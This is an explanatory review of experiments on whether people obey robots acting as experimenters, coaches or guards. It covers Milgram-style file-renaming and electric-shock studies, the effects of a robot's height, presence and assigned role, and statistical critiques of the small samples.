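# Do People Obey Robots and AI Systems That Act as Authorities, and What This Means for Coercion

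## What does it mean to obey a robot, and how is it measured?

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people respond to and work with robots. A small part of it deals with robots in positions of authority, such as those that run an experiment, coach a trainee, guard a door or lead people out of a building. Researchers in this area ask whether people do what the robot tells them, how this compares with obedience to a human in the same role, and why people comply or refuse. They take much of their method from social psychology, especially the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in the early 1960s.

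The "why" is the hard part, as a simple case shows. A visitor wants to leave a public building on a Sunday afternoon. In front of the door stands a large robot with two arms, and a voice from its loudspeaker tells her that this exit is closed and that she should use the other one, thirty metres away. She has never seen the robot before, and the door behind it looks perfectly ordinary. She turns back. (Researchers have staged nearly this scene with real passers-by.)

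If a robot tells a woman that an exit is locked and she turns back, we learn little by recording only that she did as she was told, because she could have had at least five reasons. She may trust the robot's information as she would a printed sign, in which case she would use the exit if she saw somebody else leave that way. She may believe that the robot has a right to direct people there, as a guard does, and would then turn back even if she could see that the door worked. She may fear a penalty, such as a fine or a call to security, and would go through if she were sure that nobody was watching. She may comply out of politeness or curiosity, which might take her thirty metres out of her way but probably not three hundred. Or she may be deferring to the building's management, which she assumes put the robot there, and give the robot itself almost no weight.

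Belief in a right to command is easy to confuse with fear of a penalty, because human bosses and police officers usually inspire both. In the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the robotics researcher Shane Saunderson separates the two by dividing authority into two types. Formal authority comes from a role, such as parent or teacher. What he calls real authority comes from control over decisions, often about rewards and punishments. A robot can have either type without the other.

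HRI researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust. An influential evacuation study asked participants afterwards whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have nudged them towards saying yes. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they would comply, without mentioning trust in the question. They described or showed three encounters in which an unfamiliar robot asks a person to follow it during a fire alarm, to put an identity document on its back, or to unplug another robot's internet cable.

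Some of the answers had little to do with trust. One person wrote of the fire that "my only option is to follow". Others invented a job for the robot, such as checking whether visitors were supposed to be in the office, and one was ready to listen because it looked like something from *Star Wars*. It also mattered who had deployed the robot. Of 50 people in an online study, 26% would have handed over their identity document, and 38% would have if they learned that a security guard had deployed it. The request mattered more. In a separate study with videos, 93% said they would follow a roughly human-shaped robot out of the fire, but only 25% would give the same model their document.

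The fire answer doesn't fit neatly into any of the five reasons. It is closest to trust in the robot's information, but the person trusts the robot only for lack of a better source. Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that following a robot reveals trust only when people feel both a risk and a real choice, and that only the request for identification, out of their three encounters, offered both. All of this is based on what people said they would do, not on observations of them in these situations.

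### The terms

*Compliance*, the broadest term researchers use here, means doing what another party asks or tells you to do, for any reason, when you could have refused. The visitor at the door complied, whatever her reason. *Obedience* means complying with an order because you believe that whoever gives it has authority. If she turned back only because she believed the door was locked, she complied without obeying. If she turned back because she believed the robot acted for the building's management, she obeyed, and the robot had *delegated authority*, the kind a machine has because people believe it acts for a person or institution.

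*Conformity* means changing one's answer or behaviour to match a group, without being ordered to. If three people ahead of her had turned round, she might have done the same without listening to the robot. *Overtrust* means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. Whether she overtrusted the robot depends on facts she may not have had, such as whether the door was really locked and how often the robot had been wrong before.

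*Legitimacy* is the belief that an authority is entitled to give orders and that people ought to obey it. Because it is a belief, nobody can tell from a person's behavior alone whether she holds it. *Coercion* is getting people to act against their will by threatening or imposing a cost. The two can occur together. For example, a driver may think parking fines are proper but pay this one only because it doubles next week. Both matter for a *machine enforcer*, a robot or AI system that gives orders, monitors rules or imposes penalties on people.

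Walking to the other exit can therefore fit several of these labels at once. Suppose the visitor takes the robot for the building's guard, the robot has malfunctioned and the door is actually open, and the robot's message includes a threat of a fine that she doesn't want to risk. If she walks to the other exit, she has complied, obeyed, overtrusted the robot and given way to coercion.

Researchers do not distinguish obedience from compliance this sharply. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, use "obedience" when people carry on with a tedious task at a robot's urging, while Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, use "compliance" for nearly the same behaviour. The difference in terminology does not indicate what either team found.

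### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man met a supposed second volunteer, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who was actually a trained accomplice. The two drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips were marked "Teacher", so the real participant always got that role. He then saw the learner strapped into a chair in the next room, with an electrode on his wrist.

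The teacher sat at a panel with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above them went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The teacher received a real 45-volt shock as a sample, but the learner never received any. The teacher read out word pairs and then tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer, he announced the voltage and gave a shock, moving up one switch each time. The learner followed a schedule, getting about three answers wrong for each one right. He did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and was silent after that. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

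When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a *prod*, a scripted phrase that urges a participant to continue after they object. He had four prods and used them in a fixed order, moving to the next only if the last one failed. He first said "Please continue," then "The experiment requires that you continue." Next he said it was "absolutely essential" to go on, and finally that the teacher had no other choice. If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he gave in but objected again later, the experimenter started again from the first prod.

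Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they expected about 1% of people to reach the last switch, but 26 of the 40 men did. Five stopped at 300 volts, four at 315, and the other five stopped between 330 and 375. Many of those who went on sweated, trembled and stuttered, and one man's nervous laughter became so violent that the experimenter had to halt the session.

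This design largely removes one of the five reasons, fear of a penalty. The experimenter could not punish anyone, and the men knew they would keep their $4.50 just for turning up. The design does not separate the other four reasons. The participants had an expert's word that the shocks did no lasting damage, they were at a famous university, and they had volunteered and may have felt that they owed the experimenter something. Milgram listed all of these as possible causes, and psychologists still argue about which of them led the men to obey.

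Distress on this scale is the main reason researchers now prefer a milder version. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated one of Milgram's later variants with 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protests aloud. In Milgram's own data, 79% of the people who went past 150 volts continued to the end, so a participant who is ready to go on at that point would probably have gone all the way. This estimate assumes that people today would drop out at the same rate as Milgram's participants. The share of Burger's participants who were ready to go on was only slightly below Milgram's.

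### From shocks to dull work

Much of the robot research replaces the shocks with a boring task. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename computer files, a tedious task with no visible purpose, while a small humanoid robot acted as the experimenter and urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a session ended after 80 minutes or the participant's fifth objection, and participants were told twice beforehand that they could quit at any time.

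The change makes the experiment harmless but keeps the authority, the task, the participant's wish to stop, and the scripted pressure to continue. It also removes the moral conflict, because a person who renames files for an hour gives up time and patience, but nobody in the next room appears to suffer. The results are therefore much better evidence of how much tedium people will tolerate at a machine's request than of whether they would hurt someone on its orders.

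When these studies were run, most robots could not argue with a reluctant participant, so researchers usually used the *Wizard of Oz* method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe acts by itself. In the file-renaming study, the operator sat in an adjacent room and chose the robot's words and gestures. The researchers told participants in advance that pauses were "thinking time", which the robot signalled with a blinking light on its chest.

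Researchers who secretly operate a robot need to stay hidden, because a participant who suspects a human is behind the robot may be obeying the human. Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, interviewed 11 researchers about how they do this. The operators keep to prepared answers, even when these fit badly, and some wait a second or two before replying although they could answer sooner. They also avoid stop-and-go driving and remarks on things the robot has no obvious way to see. Concealment sometimes fails. One interviewee made a voice assistant announce the end of a task as soon as two participants had finished, and one of them guessed that the experimenter was watching.

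The simplest outcome to report is the share of people who finish, but it depends on the time limit the researcher sets. The same people would produce different shares under a 20-minute limit and an 80-minute limit. Haring and colleagues instead measured compliance in extra minutes. Their participants practised spotting military vehicles in blurry radar images, and whenever someone asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. The team had to exclude five of its 74 recruits because they recognised the coach's prods as Milgram's.

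Questionnaires about how much authority a robot seems to have cannot replace observing what people do. Chang and colleagues showed 942 people videos of a robot that behaved either the way operators normally make it behave or in the opposite way, with open-ended chat, irregular pauses and comments on things behind it. Their analysis linked the odd behaviour to more compliance with small requests, such as filling in a form, even though people rated that robot as having less authority. The participants only imagined themselves in the scene, so the effect may not carry over to a real encounter, but it suggests that compliance rates are not a reliable measure of authority.

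### Why a robot's rate needs a human's beside it

In the file-renaming study, 46% of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes under the robot. This figure is nearly impossible to interpret on its own, because people who agree to take part in an experiment will do a good deal of pointless work for whoever is running it. Some of the 46% would have continued under any experimenter. Cormier and colleagues therefore ran the same task with a human in a lab coat, and 86% stayed to the end, as IEEE Spectrum reports. The robot kept a little more than half the share of participants that the human did.

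Milgram's 65% cannot serve as the human figure for every later study, because his own rates changed with the set-up. According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to 450 volts in a pilot experiment where the learner gave no feedback, and 40% did when teacher and learner sat in the same room. Since rates varied this much with the same researcher and machine, a robot's rate in one task is weak evidence of a human's rate in another.

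For the comparison to be fair, the human and the robot also have to behave similarly. In the file-renaming study, the robot's replies were less varied than the human's because the researchers thought participants would expect this of a robot. Part of the gap between 46% and 86% could therefore come from the human's better conversation. Haring and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the human coach to prepared statements and restricted movement, like the robots, and having the coach ignore questions outside the script. But a human coach who doesn't respond when spoken to may well have less authority than an ordinary one.

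Even a well-matched human comparison group shows how a robot compares with a person, but not how many participants would have continued with nobody urging them, or with the same four prods printed on a sheet of paper. Researchers have to run those groups as well to find out.

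## Do people obey a robot that orders them to continue a task they want to stop?

Many people do. In the laboratory experiments that follow Milgram's design most closely, roughly 40% to 60% of participants finished a dull task when a robot urged them to continue, and 18 out of 20 pressed every switch they were asked to press on a fake shock generator. People usually obey a human in the same role more. It is hard to say how much more, because most of the groups were so small that two or three people refusing could change the results.

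### Renaming files

Most later studies copy the file-renaming study by Cormier and colleagues, in which 46% of participants stayed to the end when a robot gave the orders and 86% did when a human gave them. Two members of the team, Derek Cormier and James Young, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants believed they were producing examples for a machine-learning system that needed as much data as they could give. They changed the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand, in successive batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, without knowing beforehand how many batches there were.

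The human experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The robot was a Nao, a plastic humanoid 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. When someone tried to quit, the experimenter first said "Please continue. We need more data," then said that there wasn't enough data yet, that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. These prods were gentler than Milgram's and left out his last one, which would have sounded absurd to people who knew they could leave.

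Cormier and Young had expected people to more or less ignore the robot, so the 46% figure surprised them. The size of the human's lead is uncertain, though, because the groups were small. The percentages fit 6 people out of 13 with the robot and 12 out of 14 with the human. For groups of that size, the 95% interval for the gap (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 5 percentage points to well over 60. The human probably had more authority in this experiment, but the advantage could have been modest or enormous.

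*Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015), a later study from the same University of Manitoba laboratory, compared a humanoid with robots of other shapes, and a robot that seemed to act by itself with one that seemed to have a remote operator. Of the 32 participants, 44% stayed to the end. Those who thought the robot was autonomous protested less but did not obey noticeably more often.

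In the longer 2016 paper, Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared the Nao with a disc-shaped robot and a computer server fitted with lights and a voice. They found that 46% of participants obeyed the Nao, 38% the disc, 50% the server and 86% the human experimenter. The figures for the Nao and the human match those from 2013, and Cormier is a co-author, so they almost certainly come from the same sessions and are not a replication. A single participant would have changed the disc's or the server's figure by about ten percentage points, so the results don't show that a talking server commands more obedience than a humanoid.

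*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) reports a more independent test from Poland, in which people again renamed files. Of those supervised by a humanoid robot, 63% obeyed, compared with 75% of those supervised by a human. The robot was a Pepper, which is about the height of a child. According to SWPS University, where the team works, the experimenter prodded people whenever they seemed reluctant, which included pausing for more than ten seconds. In the Canadian study, people were prodded only after they tried to quit. Someone in the Polish study could be prodded just for taking a short rest, so its 63% and the Canadian 46% don't measure quite the same thing.

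Maj and colleagues call the robot's obedience rate "notably lower" than the human's, while the university's account calls it "slightly lower". A 12-point gap could be described either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 63% and 75%, researchers would need about 230 people in each group, far more than experiments with robots usually recruit.

People also worked more slowly for the robot. They renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the human. SWPS University reports an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, but 82 seconds can't be typical, because 224 files at that pace would take about five hours. A few people who had almost stopped probably pulled the average up. The drop in files, about 37%, is more reliable, and it affects how to interpret the 63%, because someone who stays for the whole session but does very little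 of the work still counts as obedient by the usual measure. Milgram's teachers couldn't partly comply in this way, since they either pressed the next switch or didn't.

### Practising under a coach

Measuring how many minutes people continue avoids some of this and gives more information about each participant than a yes or no does. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring's team told people to practise finding military vehicles in radar images until they felt ready for a test, which did not exist, with a pass mark of 850 points. Every 25 images, the screen showed an invented score slightly above the pass mark to give participants reason to think they had practised enough. The team added the scores because a pilot without them hardly worked. Its 20 participants practised for an average of 92 minutes, and many felt too unsure of themselves to ask for the test.

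A coach called Alex sat beside the screen, or appeared on a video link in some of the civilian sessions. Each time a participant pressed the button for the test, Alex urged more practice, and the fifth press ended the session. The first prod was "Please continue with practice." By the fourth, Alex said that the participant's performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to go on. The robots ran on a fixed program, with no hidden operator. Sixty students at an American university took part, followed by 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy.

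The table shows how long people went on, and how many more images they inspected, after they first asked to stop.

| Coach | Students: minutes | Students: images | Cadets: minutes | Cadets: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner) | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter (a two-armed robot about six feet tall) | not used | not used | 7.8 | 33 |

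On average the students had practised for about nine minutes before they first asked for the test, so the robots roughly doubled their practice time and the human more than tripled it. On this measure the human's lead is reliable, even though the groups were small. Students practised 12 minutes longer with the human than with the Nao, with a margin of five or six minutes either way. The differences between robots could easily be due to chance. Two people, both with the Roomba, ignored the coach and kept pressing the button until the session ended.

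The team had wondered whether cadets, who live under a chain of command, would comply more than students. With the robots they did not, as cadets stayed for 9.3 minutes on average and students for 9.7. With the human coach, cadets stayed six minutes longer than students, but the two groups had different coaches. The students' coach was one of the researchers. The cadets' coach was a fourth-year cadet who outranked most of the participants, since they were in their first year. The robots had no rank, although the experimenter had given them the same job. The team did not test the difference between students and cadets statistically, and the comparison is too loose to be strong evidence. The 2019 paper by Haring and colleagues adds no further support because it reports part of the same cadet data.

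Participants may not have been obeying for all of these minutes. A trainee who is told that their performance could be improved may reasonably trust the coach and keep practising. Trust is a weaker explanation for why people continued after the later prods, because in those Alex admitted that the trainee was already good enough. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them learn. Haring's team suspects that this weakened the robots' influence more than the human's, because people are quicker to give up on a machine that performs badly.

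The cadets found the targets just as accurately with a robot coach as with the human. Those with the Nao took longer over each image, 18.5 seconds against 14.1 with the human, which Haring's team interprets as a sign of continued effort. Researchers in Poland interpreted slower work under a robot as a loss of motivation. The difference in interpretation is partly justified, because the radar task has right and wrong answers and the cadets' accuracy held up, whereas taking longer to rename a file does not improve the result. The cadets also expected a test, so they had a reason of their own to work properly, which the people renaming files did not.

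### Orders to hurt someone

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested obedience with Milgram's electric shocks, a harsher task than a boring one. It used Burger's shortened procedure, which stops at 150 volts, and either a professor or a humanoid robot gave the orders.

The researchers screened out people who might recognise the experiment, which left 20 people taking orders from a professor and 20 from a robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth. Maj said that, to the team's knowledge, no one had previously shown that people will harm another human on a robot's orders.

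The robot result is striking by itself, since 18 of 20 people did what they believed was painful to somebody because a robot told them to. The claim that it made no difference who gave the orders is much weaker. Both groups obeyed at a rate of 0.9, so the observed difference is zero, with a standard error of the square root of (0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 0.095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 19 points either way, and a method better suited to small groups gives 21. The result is therefore compatible with the robot getting about 20 points less obedience than the professor in the whole population.

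If 18 people had obeyed the professor, the number who obeyed the robot would have had to fall to 11 before the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This is based on Fisher's exact test, which statisticians commonly use for groups this small.

So the shock study is hard to reconcile with the 40-point gap in the first file-renaming study, but it is compatible with the 12-point gap that Maj and colleagues found later. Maj, Grzyb and Doliński worked on both Polish experiments. To account for both results, we don't need to suppose that robots lose authority when the work is dull and regain it when the work is cruel, though people often present the two experiments as that kind of puzzle.

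The procedure would also probably hide a difference if one existed. When nearly everybody obeys the human, the robot can't do much better, and a somewhat weaker authority may still get nearly everyone to obey, which is called a ceiling effect. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues had already found 90% obedience in Poland with a human experimenter in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, so the team was working near the ceiling from the start. All 40 men in Milgram's 1963 experiment also went past 150 volts. The Polish team used an easier test of obedience than Burger did, because it counted people who pressed the 150-volt button, while Burger counted people who were ready to go on after hearing the learner protest at 150 volts.

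The two kinds of task also give people different opportunities to quit. Someone renaming files can stop at any moment for more than an hour and gets a little more fed up with every batch. A participant playing the teacher at the shock generator decides ten times whether to continue, and the early decisions are easy.

Some psychologists would attribute the result to the laboratory setting. Participants may assume that no university would let a machine really injure someone, in which case it hardly matters who gives the orders. This seems a plausible reason for the high obedience in both groups, but it doesn't explain why a gap appeared with files, since the same university ran that experiment too. Grzyb has also come to doubt this kind of explanation in general. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) question how much of the obedience in Milgram's procedure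 depends on the prestige of science and its institutions.

Another explanation of Milgram's results is that the teacher wants to avoid both hurting the learner and offending the experimenter, and has to choose between them. If so, people should obey a robot less, because few people worry much about hurting a robot's feelings. The file-renaming and radar studies, in which the human was obeyed more than the robot, fit this explanation quite well. The 90% obedience rate looks like evidence against it, but an experiment in which almost everyone obeys isn't a fair test.

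### Immoral and embarrassing requests

Aroyo and colleagues (2018) used an android built to look like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous Japanese roboticist, and participants thought they were there to assess how well it taught. The android made 14 requests, each morally harder to accept than the one before, and repeated a request more insistently if the participant hesitated. Participants complied even with some requests they considered wrong. Chang and colleagues mention, for example, that people took a USB key from a hidden box and shredded documents. They add that the effect depended on participants knowing what the real professor had achieved, so much of the android's authority seems to have come from Ishiguro. Shredding documents in a laboratory is also much less serious than hurting a person, even if both feel improper at the time.

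Researchers who test obedience with embarrassing tasks don't need a fake victim, because participants feel real discomfort themselves. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) gave people up to 18 increasingly awkward tasks, including galloping like a horse, dancing the chicken dance and putting a condom on a banana. The instructions came from either a virtual agent (an animated character on a screen) or a human over video chat. About 45% of participants in each group completed all 18 tasks, and the two groups reported similar stress and shame.

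This is better evidence of parity than the shock study in one respect, because a rate of 45% is low enough that a ceiling effect can't be hiding a human advantage. The human instructor was also on a screen, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. That may also explain the result, if part of a human experimenter's usual advantage over a robot is that she is in the room and you would have to walk past her to leave. The radar study gives this idea only slight support. Students practised somewhat longer for a coach in the room than for one on video, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

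People may find a robot's orders less natural than a human's even when they obey both equally. In Menne (2017), a Nao robot told people to insult it or to imitate an ape. They obeyed and reported feeling ashamed, but they took longer to react than people given the same commands by a human.

### Arguing with the robot

Cormier and Young were most struck that people argued with the Nao as they would with a person, proposing compromises and trying to reason with it. Many correctly pointed out that the researchers had said they could leave whenever they liked, and then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought the robot might be broken.

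People who bargain with a robot are treating it as something that can let them stop, which would be odd if it were only a source of information. They seem to want its permission even though the researchers have already given them permission to stop. This looks more like obedience than most of the behaviour these experiments record.

However, some of the 46% who stayed with the robot may have done so out of helpfulness or curiosity. According to the paper, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum, the researchers told participants that they were also helping the engineering department test the robot's "situational artificial intelligence". If you think you are testing a robot's intelligence, arguing with it is reasonable, and so is staying to see what it says next. A participant who suspected a fault might have thought the engineers would want to see that too. Participants with the human experimenter were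 not told this cover story. The paper also notes that participants sometimes shifted the authority from the robot to a person, in which case they were obeying someone who wasn't in the room.

People in the radar study also talked back to the robot coach, Alex, sometimes in strong language, though that study had no story about testing a robot's intelligence. The experimenter was watching and listening over a webcam they didn't know was live. Talking back had no effect, because Alex stayed silent whenever a remark fell outside its script. The robot in the Polish shock study also kept strictly to the pattern its designers had set, while Cormier's Nao could improvise only a little.

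A robot that converses through a large language model could answer these objections, and obedience might then be quite different. The nearest evidence is the video study by Chang and colleagues, but their robot combined open-ended conversation with other unusual behaviours, so the effect of conversation alone is unknown. The viewers also weren't doing a tedious task that they wanted to stop.

It's not clear whether fluent conversation would make people more or less likely to obey a robot. A robot that could offer a deal, such as one more batch and then a break, might persuade some of the people who walked out on the Nao to stay. But the participants' best argument was that they were free to go, and a robot that understood the argument might agree. Researchers testing this will have to decide beforehand what the robot says when a participant asks whether she may leave, and that decision could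 easily matter more than the robot's body or voice.

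## Does a robot's authority come from its body, its role or the people behind it?

A robot's body seems to matter less than its role or the people behind it. Changing a robot's shape or height has had small or uncertain effects on whether people do what it asks, although people comply more with a robot in the room than with the same robot on a screen. Putting a robot in charge can make people less willing to take its advice. The people behind the robot probably matter a great deal, but researchers have tested their influence least, because a human researcher has introduced the robot and vouched for it in nearly every laboratory experiment.

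### The body

Bainbridge, Hart, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of physical presence in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011). People moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in front of them or on a live video feed. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily either way, but they were more likely to follow an unusual request, to throw books away, when the robot was physically there.

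The request to throw away books comes closest to testing authority, because discarding a perfectly good book feels wrong, whereas a greeting is easy. Gestures can be harder to read on a flat screen, so some people may not have understood what the robot wanted. But when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clear, people still complied more with the physically present robot. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen.

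Physical presence may have only a modest effect when the request is dull rather than strange. In the radar study, *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, students kept practising for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on video, but the number of images they inspected did not differ significantly. Those averages include the human coach, and presence matters for humans too. Milgram found more compliance when the person giving the orders was close by. An experimenter who moves to another room still has the same job, expertise and university affiliation, so presence seems to strengthen an authority that comes from somewhere else, perhaps because refusing someone face to face is awkward.

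A human-like appearance alone adds little to a robot's authority. On a 100-point scale of human-likeness, the Nao scores about 46 and the modified Roomba less than 1, yet students practised for almost exactly as long with either. Both robots used the same synthetic voice and followed the same program, so the result concerns only appearance. Haring's team suggests that people may have thought the two had similar minds because they behaved identically. The team added the much larger Baxter partly because the small robots looked "cute", but it did no better. As in the experiments by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of the robot's form, but a very large one would probably have shown up.

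The best-controlled experiment on height suggests that people comply more with a shorter robot, the opposite of what one would expect if the robot were a person. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) built a robotic service table from stackable modules, so that they could change its height from 95 to 132 centimetres and nothing else. They recruited 44 students and gave each a ten-minute computer task. The researcher then said the experiment was over and left to fetch the paperwork for their course credit. While she was away, the table rolled in, stopped just over a metre from the student and presented a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question personality questionnaire. Students could stop after every 25 questions. A hidden operator drove the table by remote control, and it never spoke.

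About as many students picked up the tablet from the short table (17 of 22) as from the tall one (15 of 22). But those who met the short table answered an average of 133 questions, compared with 81 among those who met the tall one. They also reported less discomfort (1.9 compared with 2.7 on a nine-point scale).

Faber and colleagues call the difference in questions significant, with a p-value of 0.05, but their test statistic gives a value of about 0.052, just above the usual threshold. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 105 questions. The result is too weak to conclude that short robots get more compliance, but it is better evidence against the idea that a taller robot gains authority as a taller person might. The students were also sitting down, so the tall table may have loomed over them in a way it would not over someone standing. When they explained their behavior,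 none of them mentioned the table's size. They said they had wanted to help, were curious, or had an exam to study for.

Height may work differently when a known person speaks through the robot. Faber and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Rae and colleagues with telepresence robots, which carry a live video call on wheels. When the robot was shorter than the participant, its human operator had less authority. Perhaps people apply the human rule about height to the person on the screen but not to a machine, though two experiments with such different robots are not enough to establish this. A menacing manner may not help a robot either. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams found that a guard robot's perceived aggression had no significant effect on whether people followed it.

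### The role

Geiskkovitch and colleagues thought that a robot's perceived authority might explain obedience better than its form did. This is plausible, but a correlation between perceived authority and obedience could arise in either direction. People who have spent 80 minutes renaming files for a robot may decide afterwards that it was in charge, because that would explain why they obeyed.

Assigning the role at random avoids that problem. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, gave 32 people hard memory and attention tasks with a Pepper robot. In one task, a participant listened to a string of directions (up, left, left, down) and had to say where on a grid they led. The participant gave a first answer, Pepper suggested a different one, and the participant gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far Pepper's suggestions changed people's answers.

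For half the participants, Pepper was the experimenter. It called them in when they knocked, told them to take a seat and ran the session alone while Saunderson watched through a camera. Saunderson told Popular Science that most of these participants looked uncomfortable for at least the first half-minute (*Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*). For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

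Pepper also controlled money, even in the helper role, because rewards and penalties were a separate part of the design. Everyone did the set of tasks twice, once with a robot that offered rewards for correct answers and once with a robot that imposed penalties for wrong ones.

Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter. According to Popular Science, the helper persuaded both men and women about 60% of the time. As the experimenter, Pepper persuaded women about 45% of the time and men about 25%. It was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties.

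Saunderson's main explanation is legitimacy. He argues that people accept an authority when they feel they share an identity with it and trust it to reach a common goal, and someone who has just met their first social robot has little basis for either. He also suggests *reactance*, the urge to do the opposite when one's freedom feels threatened. As evidence, he points to the men's greater resistance and a review of 70 studies in which men defied authority figures more than women did.

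We can't separate these two explanations with this data, because under either one people would give less weight to the suggestions of a robot in charge, which is what happened. The difference between men and women fits reactance slightly better, but only 16 people had Pepper as the experimenter, so each of those percentages comes from perhaps eight people. Saunderson calls that reading speculative. A better test would change one cause at a time. Making the robot politer should reduce reactance without making the robot more legitimate, while having the head of the department briefly introduce it should make it more legitimate without changing its manner.

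Saunderson and Nejat explain the effect of rewards and penalties with prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If Pepper's suggestion seemed safer than their own guess, people would follow it to secure a reward but trust their own guess to avoid a penalty. This explanation doesn't involve authority. But the University of Toronto describes the rewards as coming before the penalties, and if everyone did the tasks in that order, people may just have become less impressed with Pepper over time.

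A more serious problem with the comparison of roles is that when Pepper was the helper, a human scientist was in the room and treated its opinion as worth having. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* plays a recording from the study in which the experimenter hears a participant's first guess and then asks Pepper what it thinks. When Pepper ran the session, nobody vouched for it. Either the helper's humbler role or its stronger human backing could have made it more persuasive.

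The study also measured persuasion rather than obedience. People often follow a manager's instructions while privately thinking the manager is wrong. Such people would look obedient in the file-renaming study and unpersuaded in this one, so we can't infer from Pepper's poor results that people would refuse its orders. All the participants stayed to the end of the session, including those who answered only to a robot.

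### The people behind the robot

Some participants in the file-renaming study seemed to feel answerable to a person behind the robot. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that when someone had objected too often, the robot, called Jim, said it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over. Several people looked nervous or guilty. One begged Jim not to tell the researcher, apologised, and said, "I didn't want to stop the research."

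That participant apologised to the robot, worried about what a human would think and cared about the project, all within a few seconds, so it is hard to say which of these kept them at the desk. When asked directly, 76% of participants called the robot a legitimate authority but found it difficult to explain why. Since only 46% obeyed to the end, at least three in ten must have thought the robot legitimate and quit anyway.

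The robot also had some authority independent of the researcher. The team introduced it as having advanced artificial intelligence, according to their account for the World Economic Forum. A participant could have deferred to it as an expert on how much data a learning system needs, much as people follow a satnav without wondering who made it.

In their file-renaming study, Geiskkovitch and colleagues did not find that people obeyed a robot more when they knew a human was controlling it, as one might expect if people were obeying the human through the robot. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, looked for this effect with a wider range of requests. They asked 33 people to imagine visiting a friend's empty house, where a Pepper robot would help them feed the cat. They told 16 of them that Pepper was autonomous. They showed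 the other 17 the control room and its operator, who came in before each task, adjusted the robot and announced that it was ready. An operator actually controlled Pepper in both groups.

Pepper asked the visitors to show an identity document, fill the cat's bowls, play Sudoku and dance. Thirteen of the 16 people who thought it was autonomous showed their document, as did 12 of the 17 who had met the operator. Seven people in the first group danced, and eight in the second. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the 11-point gap in showing the document has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. People who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere, perhaps because a robot with an operator seems to be passing on somebody else's words.

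Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not show whether robots' authority comes from the people behind them. If participants obey a robot because they have a person in mind, that person is more likely to be the researcher who recruited them than the technician operating it from the next room, and the researcher is responsible for the robot in both groups.

Human backing may partly explain why people responded so differently to a robot's request for identification. Three quarters of the people in Fallahi's study showed Pepper their identity document, whereas only about a quarter of those in the online study by Weerawardhana and colleagues said they would hand theirs over. Showing a document is a smaller step than handing it over, and the online participants only imagined the scene. But Fallahi's participants had also come to a university building, where a researcher had told them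 that the robot would give all the instructions. The most direct evidence that human backing raises compliance comes from the online study, where more people said they would comply when they learned that a security guard had deployed the robot, but the increase was only about six people out of 50.

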